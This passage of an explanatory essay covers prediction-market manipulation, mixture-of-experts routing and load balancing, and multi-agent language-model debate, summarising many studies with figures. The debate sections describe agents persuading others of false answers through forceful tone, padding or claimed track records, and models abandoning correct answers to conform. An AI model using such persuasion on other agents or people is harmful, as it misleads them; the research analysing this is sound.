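*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) provides some evidence for the mechanism. It examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". What they overpay goes to market makers, who quote prices to anyone, and covers the market makers' losses to better-informed traders. Mistaken bettors therefore help pay for a market in which informed people can trade cheaply. Laboratory results are mixed, and in some experiments well-funded, single-minded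 manipulators have misled people who relied on the price.

The argument also holds only if informed traders have enough money and time. The Romney trader attracted opponents, and the most successful of them made $867,059 by betting heavily on Obama. Yet on election night Intrade's price stayed wrong for hours, even though anyone could compare it with Betfair's, and it recovered only when the Romney trader stopped buying.

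## Expert selection inside mixture-of-experts networks

In a mixture-of-experts network, an expert that is given more weight also gets more training, so it improves while its rivals fall behind. A small lead that began by chance can therefore become lasting dominance. Designers prevent this by making the experts share the work, but their methods favour underused experts, regardless of whether they are right.

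### How a router picks experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. A model can therefore hold many more parameters than it uses for each token.

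Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, set out the basic routing rule. The router computes a score sᵢ for each expert by multiplying the layer's input x by a learned matrix. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights:

Gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

All other experts get a weight of zero and don't run. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

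y = G₁E₁(x) + G₂E₂(x) + … + GₙEₙ(x)

For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 73% and 27%.

### Responsibility and Bayes' rule

The idea goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). In their network, every expert ran on every input, and the router weighted their outputs. Earlier systems had compared the blended output with the correct answer, so each expert learned to cancel the errors left by the others. To make the experts compete instead, Jacobs and colleagues scored each one on its own answer.

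Let d be the correct answer, oᵢ the answer of expert i, and pᵢ the router's weight on that expert. Treat each answer as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of one. The probability that expert i gave to the correct answer is then proportional to

Lᵢ = e^(−(d − oᵢ)² / 2)

The training loss is the log loss of the linear pool, −ln(p₁L₁ + … + pₙLₙ), apart from a constant. Differentiating it shows how training changes the network. Raising the score of expert i reduces the loss at a rate of hᵢ − pᵢ, where

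hᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + … + pₙLₙ)

This is Bayes' rule. The router's weight pᵢ is the prior probability that expert i is the right one for this input, Lᵢ is the likelihood, and hᵢ is the posterior, or the expert's share of responsibility for the example. Jacobs and Jordan point out in a companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, that training moves the router's weights towards these posteriors. The weights move only part of the way, whereas a market of Kelly bettors moves wealth all the way to the posterior after each bet.

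Training also corrects each expert's error, in proportion to its responsibility hᵢ, because raising the output oᵢ reduces the loss at a rate of hᵢ(d − oᵢ). An expert with a responsibility of 1% therefore learns very little from the example.

Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts to tell four vowels apart. The mixtures were as accurate as ordinary networks of similar size and needed about half as many passes through the data. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with weights of practically zero. This did no harm because two or three experts were enough for the task.

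### How an early lead grows

Suppose the correct answer is always 3. Expert A starts with an answer of 1 and expert B with 0.5, and the router initially gives them equal weight. At each update, the router's score for each expert changes by hᵢ − pᵢ, and the expert's answer changes by half of hᵢ(d − oᵢ).

| Updates so far | Router's weight on A | A's responsibility | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
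| 0 | 50% | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 62% | 89% | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 74% | 95% | 2.31 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 81% | 97% | 2.64 | 0.97 |

A starts slightly better, so it receives three quarters of the first correction. This improves its fit, so it receives an even larger share of the next one. After three updates, A is close to the correct answer and B has nearly stopped learning, although B would have done just as well with A's starting point. Luck can also decide between equally good models under Bayesian averaging, but those models stay equally good, whereas here the loser becomes worse. In a network that runs only its top-scoring expert, B would get no training once A took the lead.

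An expert can also keep its lead after it stops being the better one. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) calculated how long a neglected expert needs to recover if it becomes the better of two by a constant margin. Their formulas give the following times to reach a 50% share, in units that depend on the margin. The last column is for a rule that behaves like multiplicative weights.

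| Starting share | Ordinary training of the router | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 9.2 |

Under ordinary training, an expert with a small share recovers slowly, because the small share makes its score rise slowly and also means that a given rise in the score adds little to the share. Xu and colleagues also prove that in a simple model where the experts keep learning, no expert's share falls to zero permanently. A share can still remain tiny for a long time.

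### Collapse in early systems

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, ran into this feedback when they stacked two mixture layers. The experts that did best on the first few examples came to dominate the others. To prevent this, the network gave an expert zero weight for an example if the expert's running total of weight exceeded the average by more than a set margin. They removed this cap later in training, after the experts had specialised. On images of handwritten digits, the first layer's experts divided the images by the digit's position and the second layer's by which digit it was.

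Shazeer and colleagues saw the same thing in much larger networks, where the router tended to settle on the same few experts. They measured the effect in a language model with 256 experts, four of which ran for each input. Without balancing, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, or about 28% of all inputs instead of 1.6%. The model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per word, was 39.8. With balancing, the busiest expert handled at most 1.5 times the average load, and perplexity fell to about 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so without balancing, the other 224 experts brought no benefit.

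### Balancing the load

Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for unequal use to the training loss. Later systems commonly use a simpler version, called an auxiliary loss:

α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens sent to expert i, divided by the number it would get under an even split, and Pᵢ is the router's average score for that expert. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are eight experts, each token goes to one of them, and the scores for each token sum to one. The penalty is α if the tokens are spread evenly and 8α if one expert gets every token with a score of one. Training therefore lowers the scores of busy experts.

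This penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) found that a small α left the load badly unbalanced, while a large one made the model noticeably worse. They proposed adjusting the selection directly by giving each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing the top k. After each batch of training text, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert's load was above average and rises by 0.001 if it was below.

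Suppose a busy expert scores 0.52 on a token and an idle one scores 0.50. Their biases close the gap by 0.002 per batch, so after 11 batches the router selects the idle expert instead. Its weight in the output still depends on its original score of 0.50, because the bias affects only selection.

In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert carried 72% more than the average load under the auxiliary loss, but only 4% more under the bias method. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. DeepSeek adopted the method in DeepSeek-V3, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025).

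Like the tax on winners in internal markets, both methods apply regardless of whether an expert is right. They also balance only the total load. As Xu and colleagues note, a router can concentrate on one expert for each input while the totals stay even. An expert that handles an eighth of all text can still get nearly all the weight on medical questions, whether or not it answers them well.

### What balance costs

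Forced balance can work against specialisation. If half the tokens are code and each of eight experts must process an eighth of the total, at least four experts have to learn code, even if one could have handled it all. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a stronger balancing loss can harm the main task for similar reasons. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) adds that balancing equalises how much each expert is used without guiding what it learns, so experts may end up with overlapping skills.

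The loss of specialisation from load balancing depends on how much text the balancing covers at a time. A small batch might consist entirely of legal documents, and balancing within it would spread legal text over every expert. *Expert Divergence Learning* cites 2025 work in which balancing over a much larger batch improved specialisation. The router can then send most legal text to a few experts, as long as the others get enough other text.

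### Whether a few experts still do most of the work

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) notes that experts can still process vastly different numbers of tokens despite balancing, and *CRAFT* (2026) describes "hot" and "cold" experts in deployed models. *CRAFT* attributes the difference to language, in which a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a "standing committee" of experts dominates whatever the topic. They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and grouped the questions into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, then kept those with the best combination of high and steady rank. The committees had one to five members. The table shows some of the largest.

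| Model and layer | Committee members | Experts used per token | Committee's share of weight | Share if those experts had equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |

The last column, however, suggests that committee members don't greatly outweigh the other experts chosen with them, since four of six equally weighted experts would have two thirds of the weight anyway. But the router chooses the same members for both algebra and law, which is striking. Many committees are also smaller. In OLMoE, an open research model, committees never had a majority of the weight, and in some layers they had only about 15%.

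Part of the overlap may come from the method. By default, the researchers recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question. If multiple-choice prompts end the same way whatever the subject, similar choices at that point are unsurprising. However, the researchers also found small committees, which received 12% to 66% of the weight, when they ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages.

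Wang and colleagues then switched off the committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. For each of the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, mostly because the model often gave no answer. The committees clearly matter, but the researchers didn't switch off other heavily used experts for comparison.

Other studies find more specialisation. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) examined four models and found clusters of experts specialised in mathematics in some layers and mostly general-purpose experts in others. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) broke the output of mixture layers into many features, each a recognisable kind of content, and traced each one to the experts that produced it. About half of the features that an expert dominated were exclusive to it, and most pairs of experts shared almost none. Experts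 formed broad groups, such as those for code, and specialised further within them, for example in Java or web-page code. A few experts may therefore handle common words and formatting while others handle the subject matter.

### Super experts

A component's weight can be a poor guide to its influence, and mixture-of-experts networks are an extreme case. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts with extremely large outputs, regardless of how often the router chose them. They then removed these "super experts" and measured the average score on a set of tests.

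| Model | Super experts removed | Average score before | After | After removing random experts instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Super experts are in early layers, and later layers carry their huge outputs forward. The model uses these outputs to create "attention sinks", tokens that absorb attention not needed elsewhere. Without these sinks, the model's distribution of attention breaks down.

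Super experts are influential because an expert's output has no upper limit. The 1991 design pooled the experts' probabilities linearly, so an expert with a small weight had a small influence. In a modern layer, the router's weight multiplies a list of numbers that can be any size. In Mixtral, the largest output from any expert was 5,600, and the largest from any other expert was 302. As in a logarithmic pool, a small weight therefore does not protect against a badly mistaken expert. The super experts are not mistaken, since the models do far worse without them.

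### What a router score means

An expert with a high router score resembles a rich or confident trader. But the router computes the score before the expert has produced anything, so the score isn't a claim that the output is right, and the expert never states how reliable its output is. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10 and 8 give two experts weights of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of −10 and −12. An unsuitable expert can therefore get a weight of 88% if the other is even less suitable.

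No single expert produces the answer either. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 384 experts for each token across all its layers. The closest thing to a forecast is the probability that the whole network assigns to each possible next token, which depends on all 384 experts.

During training, the loss works like settlement in a market. It measures the forecast against the next token in the training text, and training adjusts the router and the chosen experts accordingly. This is less harsh than market settlement because a mistaken expert can keep its weight by learning. An expert that came to dominate through early luck will usually become accurate on the text it sees often. It is more likely to stay wrong about rare inputs, where it gets few corrections and the other experts are no better because they are untrained.

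### After training ends

*Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually freeze the router after training, which makes its choices brittle when inputs change. A frozen router doesn't become less likely to select the experts responsible for a wrong answer, however often they repeat it.

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses this risk mathematically. In its model, an input meant for one expert also contains a stronger signal typical of another expert's inputs, so the router picks the wrong expert. A legal question inside a long block of code might be misrouted this way. In this analysis, specialised experts excel when the routing is right but can do harm when it fails badly.

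Routers make such mistakes in practice. *C3PO* (2025) found a large performance gap on six benchmarks between the experts routers chose and the best available choice, and reports that routers often choose badly on difficult or unfamiliar inputs. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) found that router scores were a useful guide for choosing experts on tokens the model predicted confidently, but not on difficult ones, where other experts would have predicted better with no extra computation. Retraining only the last layer's router improved results, so some errors came from the choice of expert rather than a lack of knowledge.

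*ReForge* (2026) reports a comparable failure outside neural-network layers, in a test of a language model as a router among five video-streaming algorithms. The router scored within 0.01 of the best algorithm on the kinds of network it was built for, but 2.59 below the best on an unfamiliar 5G network. It had applied its existing ranking of the algorithms to the 5G network, where the actual ranking was different.

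However, an unfamiliar input doesn't always produce a confident choice. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) studied small add-on experts and found that router scores became more even on harder or more ambiguous inputs. A method that used more experts when the scores were close got 53.1% of these inputs right, compared with 50.3% for one that always used four. But this works only if the router's scores reflect its uncertainty. If an unfamiliar input looks like a familiar one, the router may strongly favour the wrong expert.

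Lyu and colleagues propose storing good routing choices for past examples and reusing them for similar inputs. When the memory contains nothing similar, their method falls back on the frozen router, so it helps least with the most unfamiliar inputs. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) instead adjusts the router during use, based on the text so far. This can adapt the choice of experts to a new topic, but without outside information the method cannot check whether the model's answers are true.

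## Debates among language models

Language models can also combine their judgements by arguing. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The group then votes, or a judge picks a winner. Nobody reveals the true answer during the exchange, so participants aren't penalised for being wrong, whereas a trader in a market would lose money. Participants gain influence by persuading the others or by refusing to change their own answers. In theory, one model that never changes its answer can pull all the others towards it, but in experiments, groups more often settle on an error that most members already shared.

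### How a debate runs

Researchers call the participating models agents. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the standard form of debate. Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later round, it receives the question again with the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, and writes a new answer. Debates usually run for two to five rounds, after which the most common answer becomes the group's.

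Every agent has one vote at the end of the debate, so its influence depends on how much its text changes what the other agents write. Nothing in the procedure ties this influence to how often the agent has been right.

### One agent that never updates

Repeated averaging is the simplest model of such a debate. Suppose three agents estimate the chance that a claim is true. One always estimates 0.9. The other two start at 0.3, and in every round they adopt the average of all three estimates from the round before. They move to 0.5, then to 0.63 and 0.72, and approach 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. If the confident agent had averaged too, all three would have stopped at 0.5 after one round.

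More generally, if n agents start at x and one stubborn agent holds s, the others' estimate after t rounds is

s − (s − x) × (n / (n + 1))ᵗ

A larger group delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. Closing nine tenths of the gap takes about six rounds with two other agents and about 230 rounds with 99. Real debates are short, and after three rounds a stubborn agent in a group of ten would have moved the others only from 0.3 to 0.46.

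The other agents eventually converge on the stubborn agent's estimate because their original estimates gradually lose influence. If each of the two others instead gave half the weight in every round to its own original estimate, they would settle at 0.45. If a second stubborn agent held 0.1, the agents that kept averaging would end at 0.5.

### Why debate alone doesn't raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues model agents that all update in the same way, because language models don't average numbers and most of them do change their answers. Each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it, including itself.

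Suppose five identical agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. The right answer's share rises to eight points out of ten if all five answer correctly in the first round, and falls to three out of ten if all five are wrong. On average three of the five are right, which keeps the share at six out of ten. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value, in every round. Debate by itself therefore doesn't raise expected correctness.

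If the five agents voted before debating, the majority would be right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, it would be right about 67% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and tend to be wrong together.

A stubborn agent breaks the symmetry this proof relies on, because it keeps adding points to the others' tallies and never adds any to its own. The others then drift towards its answer. Breaking the symmetry can also help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the proof to show that expected correctness rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence tracks correctness.

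Choi and colleagues also had five copies of a small model debate questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
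| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Debate sometimes beat the vote on individual benchmarks, but never on average. The version in the last row is the most relevant to domination by one component, because a central agent read the others' answers and wrote the revised answer in each round. Giving one agent this much control made the group worse than a single model working alone. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%.

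### Shared misconceptions

An average over many questions can hide what happens when most agents start out wrong. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) assumes that a language model infers an underlying idea from what it reads, then writes a reply that expresses that idea. In the paper's framework, each reply that fits an idea multiplies the odds that the next reader assigns to that idea.

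Suppose an agent gives a common misconception a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) and doubles those odds for each reply that repeats it. Five replies raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all five agents picked up the misconception from the same web pages, their replies together provide little more evidence than a single reply, which justifies only 33%. Bayesian averaging has a similar weakness, since near-duplicates of a bad model add to its weight.

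Estornell and Liu prove that as more replies share an idea, that idea alone comes to determine what an agent writes next, and the dissenting replies and even the question lose their influence. If all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round of debate changes their leading idea approaches zero as the group grows. They also prove that expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding different models may not help much, because most models learn from similar text.

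These theorems describe the power of a majority, whether it is right or wrong. In the same model, an agent whose misconception no other agent shares contributes only one factor among many, so it would need an unusually persuasive reply to win. Estornell and Liu suggest three ways to weaken shared errors: passing on only the most varied replies, keeping those most relevant to the question, or having models look for and refute misconceptions. Accuracy improved on four benchmarks with these changes.

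### Correct answers lost to the group

Groups of different models are a better test of whether a single bad agent does harm. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which was by far the weakest of these models. The groups answered commonsense questions, exam questions from many subjects, and school mathematics problems. The table shows how two rounds of debate changed the accuracy of the group's vote, in percentage points.

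| Group | Common sense | Exams | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Wynn and colleagues found that replacing one Llama agent with Mistral roughly doubled the accuracy lost to debate, even though the two stronger agents could still outvote Mistral. This suggests that one poor agent can mislead a better-informed majority. But the evidence is weak, because the accuracies have standard errors of up to four points and the researchers didn't measure whether the Mistral agent was confident.

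Across the groups, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Promising agents a payoff for correct answers didn't significantly reduce how often they abandoned them, and in many cases increased it.

Two studies from October 2026 show more directly how minorities fare. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, and did this with three different models. Of the groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer, depending on the model. The rest settled on the lone agent's answer or a new one.

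Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tracked what happened to initial majorities in debates about finance, medicine, ethics and other subjects. When a minority started with the right answer, groups of three agents ended up right about 41% of the time, but groups of seven only 12%. On ethical judgements the figure was 6%.

The pressure that silences a correct dissenter should also restrain a mistaken one. In the data of Pitre and colleagues, a mistaken minority sometimes prevailed, but was far less likely to do so than a mistaken majority. Groups that began with a correct majority ended up wrong in about 9% of cases, while groups that began with a wrong majority stayed wrong in 66%.

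### One persuasive voice

Several researchers have studied one persuader and one reader or judge instead of a group. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. One agent neutrally explained the right answer, for example that sharks can get cancer. Another argued forcefully for a false answer and admitted no doubt. A judge, the same model as the two debaters, read both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its own confidence.

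Agarwal and Khanna counted each mistake in proportion to the judge's confidence. If a judge is wrong on two questions with a confidence of 0.9 and right on eight with a confidence of 0.5, its weighted error rate is 1.8 / 5.8, or 31%, instead of 20%. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that even the smaller ones could persuade a judge to accept a false answer, often with high confidence. For most models, the weighted error rate was lowest when answers were 90 to 120 words long. Judges usually reported less confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the largest models tested, stayed fairly confident.

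The false answer was always the forceful one, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from the confident tone. A judge that already had the misconception would have chosen the false answer anyway.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, came closer to isolating what persuades a model. They picked exam questions that a model had answered correctly, then showed it a message from another model arguing for a wrong option. Some of the persuading models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the researchers could send this reasoning along, withhold it or replace it.

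| Sent along with the argument | How often the reader switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced 16 of the 19.5 points that real reasoning added, and repeating the conclusion worked even better. Content still had some effect. Another model's reasoning, which could conflict with the argument, made the message less persuasive than no reasoning did. The exact rates depend on the format. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. When Zhao and colleagues reversed this, the rates changed but the pattern across models remained.

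Weaker readers were easier to persuade, but stronger persuaders weren't noticeably more successful. Readers that reasoned before answering switched less often, by 3 points on average when the persuader withheld its reasoning and by 10 when the persuader included it. Prompting readers to check the logic and evidence also helped, although Zhao and colleagues warn that this can make models reject good arguments too.

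A claimed track record can increase a persuader's influence. Batra and colleagues attached a short description of another agent to its message. Changing the agent's described record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of its answer, relative to the reading model's own, by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Describing the agent as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied those odds by at most 2.2. Giving records more weight than titles is reasonable, but the models could not check whether the record was real.

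Models also favour text that they take to be their own. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's message as the model's own previous answer, the odds that the model would give the answer in that message rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Agents are therefore somewhat stubborn by default, which partly protects them from a confident peer but also makes them more likely to keep their own mistakes. Other researchers have found that agents designed to mislead a group can lower its accuracy.

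### Conformity or instability

An agent that drops a correct answer after reading its peers may be deferring to them, or it may change its answer whenever it has to think again or read a long text. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these explanations. They had ten copies of a small model answer hard questions over three rounds. In the debates, every agent read the other nine. In one comparison, the agents revised their own answers without reading anyone else's, and in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three cases, the agents voted at the end.

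| Model and task | One attempt by one agent | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
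| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Qwen's improvement in mathematics came from repeated attempts and voting. The agents did much better with debate than with a single attempt, but slightly better still when they revised alone.

Ministral's failure in mathematics was mostly due to instability rather than conformity. Its agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers, but they adopted the group's most common answer only 27% of the time and agreed with each other less than agents working alone did. Unrelated text alone cut accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, and the peers' actual answers lowered it by another 11 points. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer to 53% of the problems, but the group's vote was right on only 21%.

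Qwen's agents conformed much more. In mathematics, they gave the previous round's most common answer 73% of the time. Debate raised agreement to 84%, compared with 73% when they revised alone, and reading two peers had nearly the same effect as reading nine. This conformity wasn't always harmful to individual agents, which corrected 19% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 7% of their right ones.

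Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that agents leaned towards the peer that stated the highest confidence. But the agents always read their peers in order of confidence, starting with the most confident. That peer's position may explain the effect, so the finding is not direct evidence that one confident agent can sway the others.

Batra and colleagues used a similar comparison to find out when agents change their minds. They made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this stage, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer while working alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate may therefore justify a switch the model has already made.

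### Agreement and confidence after a debate

Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy once agents have read each other's answers. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, debate raised accuracy over an immediate vote by about one percentage point in two models and by a statistically uncertain half a point in the third. Debate also produced unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 percentage points more often than revising alone did.

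They measured this loss of independence by asking how many independent voters a group of three is worth. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, the answer is

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents are worth three independent voters if their errors are unrelated, and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions the agents initially disagreed about, three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with between 1.7 and 2.1 after the same number of rounds revising alone.

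Confidence isn't a reliable warning either. Pitre and colleagues had agents state their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 in every round. It rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 in debates that ended with a right one. Agents finished at 89 in the wrong debates and 93 in the right ones, so they must have started at about 79 and 88. Discussion therefore removed more than half of the difference. Confidence had more room to rise in the wrong debates because it started lower, which may explain part of the result.

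The probabilities that models assign to their own words may be more informative than the confidence they state, but this seems to depend on the agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates between an agent that built an argument and another that audited it, on a task of scoring work against a rubric. Given one piece of reasoning with a critical failure and one without, the builder's probabilities identified the failure 80% of the time and the auditor's 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

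### Where debate helps

Debate has produced much larger gains on logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Agents of different strengths discussed the characters one at a time. The share of four-character puzzles that the group's majority answer got completely right rose from 17% before debate to 69% after. With eight characters, it rose from 3% to 36%. A separate supervisor model broke ties, but this can't explain the whole gain, because individual agents' accuracy on the smallest puzzles also rose, from 35% to 77%.

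Wu and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that revised their answers alone, and Qwen's results in mathematics show how much revising alone can help. Still, debate may suit these puzzles especially well, because an agent can test a proposed solution against the characters' statements without having to decide which other agent to trust.

Stronger models also resisted wrong majorities better. When they started in a wrong majority, GPT-5 mini ended up right 30% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so as little as 3.6% of the time. Such reversals were rare, but they contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change. Most of the other experiments used small models, so they may exaggerate how easily stronger ones give in.

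In one of the teams in this study, the weakest member was also the most confident, which resembles the case of a confident, mistaken agent in a better-informed group. That team did worse than a more balanced team. But the two teams contained different models, and the agents couldn't see each other's confidence, so the result doesn't show that confidence caused the worse performance. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues let the agents see each other's stated confidence and found no significant effect on accuracy.

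Access to evidence made the largest difference in the experiments by Pitre and colleagues. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, groups failed 75% of the time without a search tool and 36% with one. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on the failure rate. A search during the debate can turn up a document that shows a confident agent is wrong, whereas additional agents may only repeat what it said.

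## Language models weighted by stated confidence or by stakes

In a typical debate, every model has one vote at the end, however sure it is. An aggregator could instead give confident answers more weight, or let the models bet on their answers. Weighting by stated confidence gives a confident but mistaken model extra influence without penalizing it for being wrong. Betting does penalize a mistaken model, but this reduces its influence only if it learns from its losses or runs out of money, and betting helps little if the other models make the same mistake.

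### When a confident vote should count for more

In a confidence-weighted vote, each model gives an answer and a confidence between zero and one, and the answer with the highest total confidence wins. If two models choose A with confidences of 0.5 and 0.4 and a third chooses B with 0.95, B wins, although A would have won a plain vote.

If the confidences are accurate, a vote weighted by confidence can even give the surest model too little weight. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two models choose A with a confidence of 0.6 each while a third chooses B with 0.9. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of B are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, but A wins the vote by 1.2 to 0.9.

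The result of a confidence-weighted vote depends on how the models' confidences compare within each question. If every model inflated its confidence by a fifth, every total would rise by a fifth and the same answer would win. A weighted vote can also match an unweighted one when the models are perfectly calibrated, for example if they all report 0.9 confidence on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. Weighting helps only if, when models disagree, those with the right answer tend to be more confident.

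People don't always meet this condition. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered the same questions separately and took the more confident member's answer. This usually worked well. But on questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair, because people's confidence reflected how popular their answer was rather than how accurate.

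### Plain and weighted votes compared

Researchers have compared the two kinds of vote in several settings. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in three ways and combined each version's several attempts at the same problems. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) combined different models' verdicts on which of two answers was correct. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) averaged the probabilities from four small models, weighting the models either equally or by how concentrated each one's probabilities were.

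| Study | Models and task | Equal weights | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Trained to separate good from bad reasoning | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained only to be correct | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained to state accurate confidence | 68.3% | 67.5% |
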